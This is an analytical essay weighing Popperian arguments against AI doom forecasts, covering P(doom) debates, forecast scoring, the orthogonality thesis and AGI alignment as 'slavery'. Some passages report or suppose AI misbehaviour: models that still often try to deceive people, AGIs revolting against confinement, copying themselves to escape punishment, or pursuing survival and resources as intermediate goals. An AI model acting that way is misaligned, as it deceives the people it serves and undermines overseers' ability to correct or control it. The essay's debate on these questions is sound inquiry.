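Shapira released a podcast debate with Masrani and Chugg in November 2024. He asks all his guests for their "P(doom)", the probability that humanity faces a catastrophe of this kind. Chugg would not give one, because it would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day. Masrani put the idea in the same category as the Rapture. Shapira then asked whether humanity was crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but admitted that he would not have said so at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

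Masrani is willing to say how strongly he believes something, even on a scale of 1 to 10, but he objects to calling the answer a probability. His main target was Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. Masrani argued that scientists can count asteroids, but the figure for AI is only a feeling, and calling both numbers probabilities makes them look comparable.

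Deutsch makes a similar objection to Ord's estimates and adds that even the asteroid calculation has gaps. Astronomers can work out the odds for rocks from the asteroid belt but not for objects from much farther away.

Chugg thought that if one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, they can make progress only by discussing weapons, alliances and incentives, and that the numbers then add nothing. Shapira asked whether it was crazy to say that nuclear war is more than ten times as likely this century as a large asteroid impact. The others did not answer directly and instead discussed what he meant by an ideal probability. Chugg is right that the arguments matter more than the numbers, but a government dividing its money between preventing wars and deflecting asteroids needs to make at least a rough comparison like Shapira's.

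Shapira then offered Chugg a bet in which he would risk $10 to win $1,000 if Kamala Harris won the election, and Chugg said he would take it. On average the bet makes money only if her chance of winning is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%, so Shapira argued that Chugg was relying on a probability whether he admitted it or not. Chugg agreed that Shapira could reduce the prize until he refused, and calculate a number from that. But he said the number would measure his willingness to bet, which is different from a probability that a statistician calculates from data.

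Masrani preferred opinion polls because they sample the people who will vote. Shapira replied that pollsters have to decide how to adjust their samples, and that in a close race those decisions can determine who appears to be ahead. So data can't be sharply separated from judgement. But pollsters can check their adjustments against the results of earlier elections, while forecasters of superintelligence have no past cases to check against.

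Shapira cited figures from Manifold, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works like a probability. Events given a 70% chance on Manifold had happened about 68% of the time. Many of the questions, such as whether one country would invade another, had no large set of past cases to draw on. Masrani answered that this sort of success was limited to events within a few years, perhaps only one. He added that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, thinks it foolish to forecast more than ten years ahead.

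Shapira took this as a major concession, and he was right that numbers based on judgement are informative if they are reliable a year ahead. But a good record over one year does not show that anyone can forecast the next hundred, and forecasts of doom usually extend further ahead than anyone has tested.

Shapira also thinks markets set a lower limit on what an AI could do, because it could run many copies of itself and combine their judgements as a market combines those of traders. This would make it a formidable planner even if it could not see far ahead. Masrani asked what probability of doom the markets implied, and accused Shapira of trusting them only when they agreed with him. Shapira answered that no market can price the end of the world, because the winners could not collect. He instead offered a private bet in which the others would give him $1,000 now, and he would pay back $2,000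 plus interest if the world still existed in twenty years. Ignoring the interest, he would break even on average if the chance of doom was 50%, which was his own estimate.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

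The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasters for telling one case from another. It takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of rain and a 30% chance of a train strike. It rains, and there is no strike:

- Rain: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Strike: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

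Her average is 0.065. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. The forecaster who always says 30% in the rainy city gets 0.21, which is barely better.

Chugg said that "superforecasters", the best performers in Tetlock's tournaments, typically score about 0.2. He took this to mean that they are right 60 to 65% of the time, which did not impress him. His figure was towards the low end, because a well-calibrated forecaster, whose probabilities match her success rate, could score 0.2 while being right anywhere from 60 to 72% of the time, depending on how much her confidence varies. He said he would have to reconsider if their accuracy kept rising to 75 or 80% or more. Shapira objected that some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict so well, and that the fair test is calibration. The low accuracy does show that foresight is limited, as Chugg says, but it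 is useful for a forecaster to know how limited her own foresight is, as a well-calibrated one does.

Popperians also have their own reason to like numerical forecasts, since Popper valued claims that risk being refuted. "AI might cause a catastrophe" rules out nothing, whereas a forecaster who gives 90% to each of a hundred unrelated events has clearly failed if only 60 happen. A single P(doom) can't be refuted this way, because any value between 0 and 1 is compatible with whatever happens. This supports Masrani and Chugg's objection to P(doom), but not their wider objection to putting numbers on beliefs.

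### Vulgopopperianism

In a 2017 blog post, Häggström described an error that he calls vulgopopperianism. A vulgopopperian who prefers one of two hypotheses finds some asymmetry that puts the whole burden of proof on the other. The error borrows from the asymmetry between refuting a law and proving one, which Popper illustrated with the claim that all swans are white. Häggström's own example compares two hypotheses about superintelligence:

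- It is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100 except by extreme luck.
- It is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, treated the hypothesis that superintelligence is hard to build like the claim that all swans are white. They thought they were entitled to assume it until somebody built a superintelligence, and they dismissed all evidence that building one is easy as "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who argues that if superintelligence is hard, there must be some provable obstacle, and that we should assume it is easy until somebody finds one. He considers both positions arbitrary.

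Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

The two hypotheses also lack the asymmetry of the swan example, because evidence could count against either one. Building a superintelligence before 2100 would refute the first. Reaching 2100 without one, after decades of unhampered progress, would count heavily against the second. Popper would not have accepted either as a default, since he held that a theory gains no justification from having survived so far.

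A reader defended the sceptics by citing Deutsch's "Creative Blocks" and arguing that existing AI contained no mechanism from which superintelligence could plausibly develop. This argument is better because it gives a reason that people can criticise. Häggström reread the essay and took it to say that true creativity involves something nobody yet understands, which he thought a respectable view. But if nobody knows what is missing, nobody can know how long it will take to find, so the essay does not favour the first hypothesis over the second.

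### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

People who expect AI to advance quickly have also accused doom forecasters of avoiding refutation. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien goals and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They write that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome.

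Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by today's models as evidence of alien goals but dismiss good behaviour as something the models were trained to display. They compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Such a plan is logically possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

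After the Effective Altruism Forum republished the essay, one reader there argued that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AI is very capable, so people have to rely on logical arguments until then. Another said the essay should have attacked a stronger version of the case, in which the AI's goals need only differ from ours as another person's might.

The essay is not quite consistent about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can be tested. It says the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. The essay's better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory after each new result, which Popper regarded as a standard way of protecting a theory from refutation. They could answer by saying in advance how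 capable an AI would have to be before its good behaviour counted against the theory.

Two of the readers discussed a bet like Shapira's to settle the matter. The sceptic would pay $1,000 now, and the other would repay $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of the world's stock markets. The sceptic put the chance of not getting his money back for ordinary reasons at about 25%, and the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1%. The odds he wanted therefore depended far more on how much he trusted a stranger to repay him than on the risk of extinction.

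### The forecasting record

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of doom. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, which beat the trend. Researchers had many new ideas during those two years, and although no graph showed what they were, their combined effect was fairly regular. This is the same kind of forecast as the patent office's, and it is evidence against the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in every respect.

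The trend also failed as Popper would have expected. Extending the slower trend from before reasoning models would have underestimated later progress, because the data did not include that new idea. Many small discoveries may average out, but a single large one can change the trend, and the next surprise may not slow progress.

Progress on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, was faster still. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. However, the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers. A forecaster predicting the score was like the teacher predicting what her class would learn, so Popper's argument about new knowledge did not apply to the forecast.

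It did apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a proof. At a seminar at Mid Sweden University in September 2025, the vice chancellor, Anders Fällström, asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve it. Häggström chose AI. He said he couldn't see the future, but people had struggled with the problem for so long that if anything happened in the near term, AI would be involved. Claude and Levent Alpöge had a proof 14 months later. A speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* had also said that they would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the problem within five years.

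Both forecasts look good now, but neither claimed much. Häggström said who would probably solve the problem if anyone did so soon, but not that anyone would. The other forecaster, who would "not be that surprised" by a proof, would not have been refuted if none had appeared. Neither gave a probability, so nobody can score them, and people naturally remember such remarks when they come true. Fällström, for example, reminded Häggström of his forecast only after the proof.

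Still, Häggström's answer is a problem for Deutsch's strict rule. The answer concerned an outcome that depended entirely on new knowledge, but it rested on a sensible explanation, namely that people had made little headway for a very long time. By Deutsch's own test, that makes it a prediction rather than a prophecy. It does not affect Popper's logical point, because neither forecaster could have said how the proof would go.

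Kokotajlo has a longer forecasting record. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021 and has since evaluated it for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The AI Futures Project credits the essay with anticipating training runs that cost $100 million, American limits on AI chip exports, and models that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. People experimenting with GPT-3 had already noticed that it did better when it worked through a problem in steps, so the last of these predictions did not forecast the content of a discovery. Kokotajlo foresaw how useful an existing idea would become, which Popper's argument allows.

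*AI 2027* will soon face a harder test because it gives dates. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the scenario will have been wrong about its central event. If superhuman AI arrives by then, Popperians could still argue that nobody knew beforehand which ideas would make it possible, but not that its arrival was impossible to predict.

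## Whether a machine equal in kind could still be dangerous

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch concludes from universality that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". His followers infer that an AGI would be a person who grew up in our culture, that people could reason with it, and that it would be no more of a threat than evil humans are now. They also think that the usual proposals for making it safe amount to slavery and would themselves create the danger. Their critics reply that an AGI could be our equal in kind and still destroy us.

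### Raising an AGI

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that if Popper was right, every thinking being creates knowledge by conjecture and criticism, whatever it is made of. To understand such a being, we would need the ideas we use to understand one another, such as culture, morality and disobedience. Creating one would be more like raising a child than writing an ordinary program, because nobody can specify in advance what it should end up thinking.

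An AGI would start with our ideas, since it would have no other culture to learn from. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* adds that it would pick up our mistakes and would need good parents. The post says people could only offer an AGI ideas and reasons, not load knowledge into its memory. The AGI would have to recreate the ideas in its own mind. The post recommends Taking Children Seriously, a Popperian approach to parenting that relies on persuasion and rejects making children do things against their will.

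Deutsch thinks open societies are already good at raising children who don't become dangerous. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* (2023), Deutsch estimated that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He would give AGIs full human rights and thinks people will have to adapt their laws, including education laws, before the first AGI arrives.

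Some AGIs would still become criminals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could punish them, because they could make backup copies of themselves. Deutsch answers that a running copy would have to share the original's hardware, and that courts could reduce an AGI's access to such resources by fining it. But a court can collect a fine only from someone it can overpower, so Deutsch is assuming that criminal AGIs would be weaker than the society punishing them.

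The figure of one in 100 million may not apply to machines either. Children differ, so a dangerous one grows up among many who are not. If a company raised one AGI and copied it 100 million times, every copy would share any flaw in the original's character. The copies might come to disagree after having different experiences, but they would start with the same aims, whereas human conspirators first have to find one another.

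### The slavery argument

Many researchers who worry about AGI want to ensure it has acceptable goals before anyone gives it power, which they call alignment. Deutsch objects that nobody can make a creative mind obedient. If engineers in 1900 had limited a machine's thoughts to subjects that seemed relevant to electricity, they would have left out the uranium atom, and the machine could never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can know beforehand which ideas a problem will need, so Deutsch expects any such limit to exclude the solution eventually.

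He also thinks it would be wrong to treat AGIs like other programs. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence* quotes his 2012 essay, which says this would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". Slaves are entitled to rebel, and he expects some AGIs would. He told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for an AGI to bring about a disaster.

Pinker replied that a machine could be free to think about anything and still have only the desires its makers gave it. Someone could ask it for a new cure, for example, without it wanting to get up and walk around. Deutsch said that a creative machine has to choose between goals, such as improving the steam engine or developing solar power, and therefore needs values that it can change. But this argument shows only that the machine must be able to change its intermediate goals, as an engineer can switch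 from steam to solar power while still wanting electricity.

Häggström objected to the slavery argument in the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). If giving an AGI our values makes it a slave, he argued, then parents who successfully teach their values to their children enslave them too. A reader answered that an aligned AGI would have goals that its owner had chosen, not its own. Häggström replied that our genes, upbringing and education determine our goals in the same way, and that he was perfectly happy with his own.

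Deutsch can partly answer this. He does not object to teaching a child values, only to raising one who lacks the mental capacity to choose another path in life. A child who learns honesty from her parents can question it later. Engineers who gave an AGI values it could examine and reject would be doing what parents do. But many people who fear AGI want it to keep the values they give it. Häggström's comparison doesn't cover that case, because no parent has ever been able to make a child incapable of changing her mind.

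In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales considers an AI that wants to serve us and has no contrary desires. Such an AI would have no motive to revolt, but Bales argues that creating it would still violate its autonomy, assuming its interests matter morally. This gives the moral part of Deutsch's argument some support from outside the Popperian camp, but servitude could wrong an AI without provoking it to rebel.

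Pinker doubted even the moral part, because a machine might behave intelligently and feel nothing. Deutsch replied that the brain only computes, so a machine with the full range of human thought would also have feelings. If he is right, people would have strong reasons not to confine an AGI, but a free one could still be dangerous. Someone could equally conclude that nobody should create an AGI if confining it would be wrong and releasing it would be dangerous.

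### Moral progress and fixed goals

In an example of Bostrom's, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paper clips turns the whole world into them, including the people. On Sam Harris's podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch said that this picture assumes morality has an unchangeable bottom layer by which everything above it is judged.

Deutsch thinks no knowledge has such a layer. People are born with desires and aversions and begin at once to revise them by correcting errors, the same way scientific theories improve. People have an inborn fear of heights, but parachutists have turned it into fun because they understand that the parachute will probably save them. Other people choose celibacy. An AGI would have to decide what to do, so it would need a morality, and Deutsch expects it would improve that morality as it improved its other ideas. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI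 safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should surpass us morally too.

Deutsch also argues that a mind with a fixed goal would think badly. He blames the lack of progress in prehistory on elders who trained children to dread any new behaviour, and he thinks a mind confined to one goal would likewise be bad at solving unforeseen problems. The comparison is doubtful, because those societies suppressed new ideas of every kind, whereas a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would use any new idea that helped. Andrew Wiles's years of work on a single theorem did not make him less creative.

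In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) explains that there is little reason to doubt this if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends. The thesis does not depend on whether Popper or the Bayesians are right about knowledge. A machine could conjecture ways of making paper clips, criticise them and discard the failures without asking whether paper clips were worth making. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Even a harmless-sounding goal could therefore bring a machine into conflict with people.

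Deutsch needs more than moral progress to answer this. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that many combinations of goals and intelligence would be impossible if moral truths motivated everyone who understood them. But the claim that moral truths motivate everyone who understands them is much stronger than the claim that such truths exist and a clever mind could discover them. The example of parachutists shows that people can change what they want, but not that understanding more makes them want better things. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses the lives of highly intelligent people to suggest that their intelligence had no strong influence on their ethics.

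Today's language models offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, a researcher known as davidad argued that strategic ability could exist without moral ability. But he thought that in practice models acquire strategic ability most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. He believed that the best models had grasped what it means to be good, while the other participant denied that any human or machine had done so. They agreed that models still often try to deceive people, so even if davidad is right, a model can understand goodness without reliably acting on it.

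A superintelligence with more interesting goals than making paper clips might be no safer. In Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, the guest rejected the orthogonality thesis and said that no superintelligence would fill the universe with paper clips because that would be "boring". But he accepted that its actions might still look horrible to us. People have far richer goals than mice do, and they still build houses on the fields where mice live.

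Deutsch himself accepts that a paper-clip maker is possible. Harris asked whether people could build one if they were stupid enough to try. Deutsch answered that our culture has ways of preventing this, but that they are imperfect and there is "no fundamental reason" why it can't happen. Harris pointed out that this is much weaker reassurance than Deutsch's argument about universality.

### Equal minds with unequal power

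Häggström told his reader that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The reader objected that Deutsch had never argued this. The objection is fair, because Deutsch wrote in the 2019 essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But how dangerous humans are depends on their numbers, weapons and organisation. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, although the Spaniards did not have a higher kind of mind than the Incas.

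The same reader quoted a Popperian blogger, Elliot Temple, who thinks that an AGI with 1,000 times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people. By that estimate, 10,000 such machines would match ten million people, and the machines might all share one goal or obey one owner.

Deutsch expects people and AGIs to settle their differences by argument, which takes time. Harris imagined AGIs that think a million times faster than we do and so get through about 20,000 years of thought in a week. Deutsch replied that after one year of thinking, their ideas would still be close enough to ours for each side to persuade the other. But at that speed, they would finish that year in about 32 seconds. Deutsch's better reply was that slower machines will come first, which might give people time to learn how to speed up their own brains.

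### Machines that are not people

The Popperian reassurances apply only to AGIs. Deutsch told The Spectator that existing large language models are not the way to build one. If he is right, nobody can count on these models to come to reject a bad goal or be persuaded by argument as a person might.

He regards the safety of such systems as ordinary engineering. For example, society decides how much safer than human drivers a driverless car must be, and engineers then meet that standard. Pinker agreed, saying that safety is mostly part of what it means for a machine to work, as brakes are part of a car. This approach is sensible when engineers can see a failure and fix it before it does much damage, but it is less helpful if a system can do enormous harm the first time it fails.

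A system can do great harm without explaining anything. Deutsch reminded Patel that plagues had killed a third or even half of the population, and germs understand nothing. Patel asked whether a program trained on financial history could make its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch doubted it, because most economic value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone, and he credited any profits to the inventor's idea. But the money would make the owner just as powerful, whoever deserved the credit. Machines have since found proofs that no mathematician knew, so a system that is not a person might also discover a new weapon.

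### When a mistake can't be corrected

Popper's method of learning from mistakes works only if people survive their mistakes. Deutsch accepts this, and told Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once" to end the human project. His general remedy is an open society with a tradition of criticism, which can find and correct errors faster than its enemies can exploit them.

Patel asked Deutsch about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Deutsch would not stop research just because it might produce new knowledge, but he said it could be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure before doing the dangerous experiments. He called deciding what to discover first "the problem of scheduling". Patel then asked whether the experiments could stop until the laboratories met some standard. Deutsch agreed that this would be reasonable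 in principle but was suspicious of a rule forcing every laboratory to stop. He also warned Pinker that bad actors would ignore a moratorium.

This is a good Popperian answer, because people can criticise a plan before they carry it out. It is also close to what many AI safety researchers want. But Deutsch compared studying AGI safety now to studying the safety of starships, since nobody knows what technology either will use. If he is right, safety research can't begin until somebody has a good idea of how to build an AGI, and by then several companies might be racing to finish one. Walker raised this danger in the dialogue with Pinker, noting that whoever cuts corners on safety may finish first.

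Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, but a black ball is an invention that would destroy the civilisation that made it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that this idea threatens political liberty as well as technological progress, because it can justify strict controls on what people do. A Popperian would object that such controls could silence critics who might notice a mistake.

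Deutsch told Patel that every white ball also reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge protects us against other dangers. He said that a ten-kilometre asteroid would once have ended the human race, whereas now it would just mean higher taxes. (This is optimistic, since nobody has yet deflected anything nearly that large.)

Whether his reply is enough depends on how quickly the chance of drawing a black ball falls. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and never changes, a civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 draws. If it falls by 1% relative to the previous draw after every white ball, the civilisation has about a 90% chance of surviving however many balls it draws. Deutsch would not put numbers on this, and he admits that the next ball could be black. Nobody knows whether AI research is producing dangers faster than defences.

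When talking to Patel about career advice, Deutsch said he distrusts making short-term goals serve a long-term one, because if the long-term goal is wrong, people may not find out for fifty years, when it is too late to correct it. By the same reasoning, people should be very reluctant to give an AGI any power they could not take back, however well they had brought it up. A pause in building one would be much easier to reverse.
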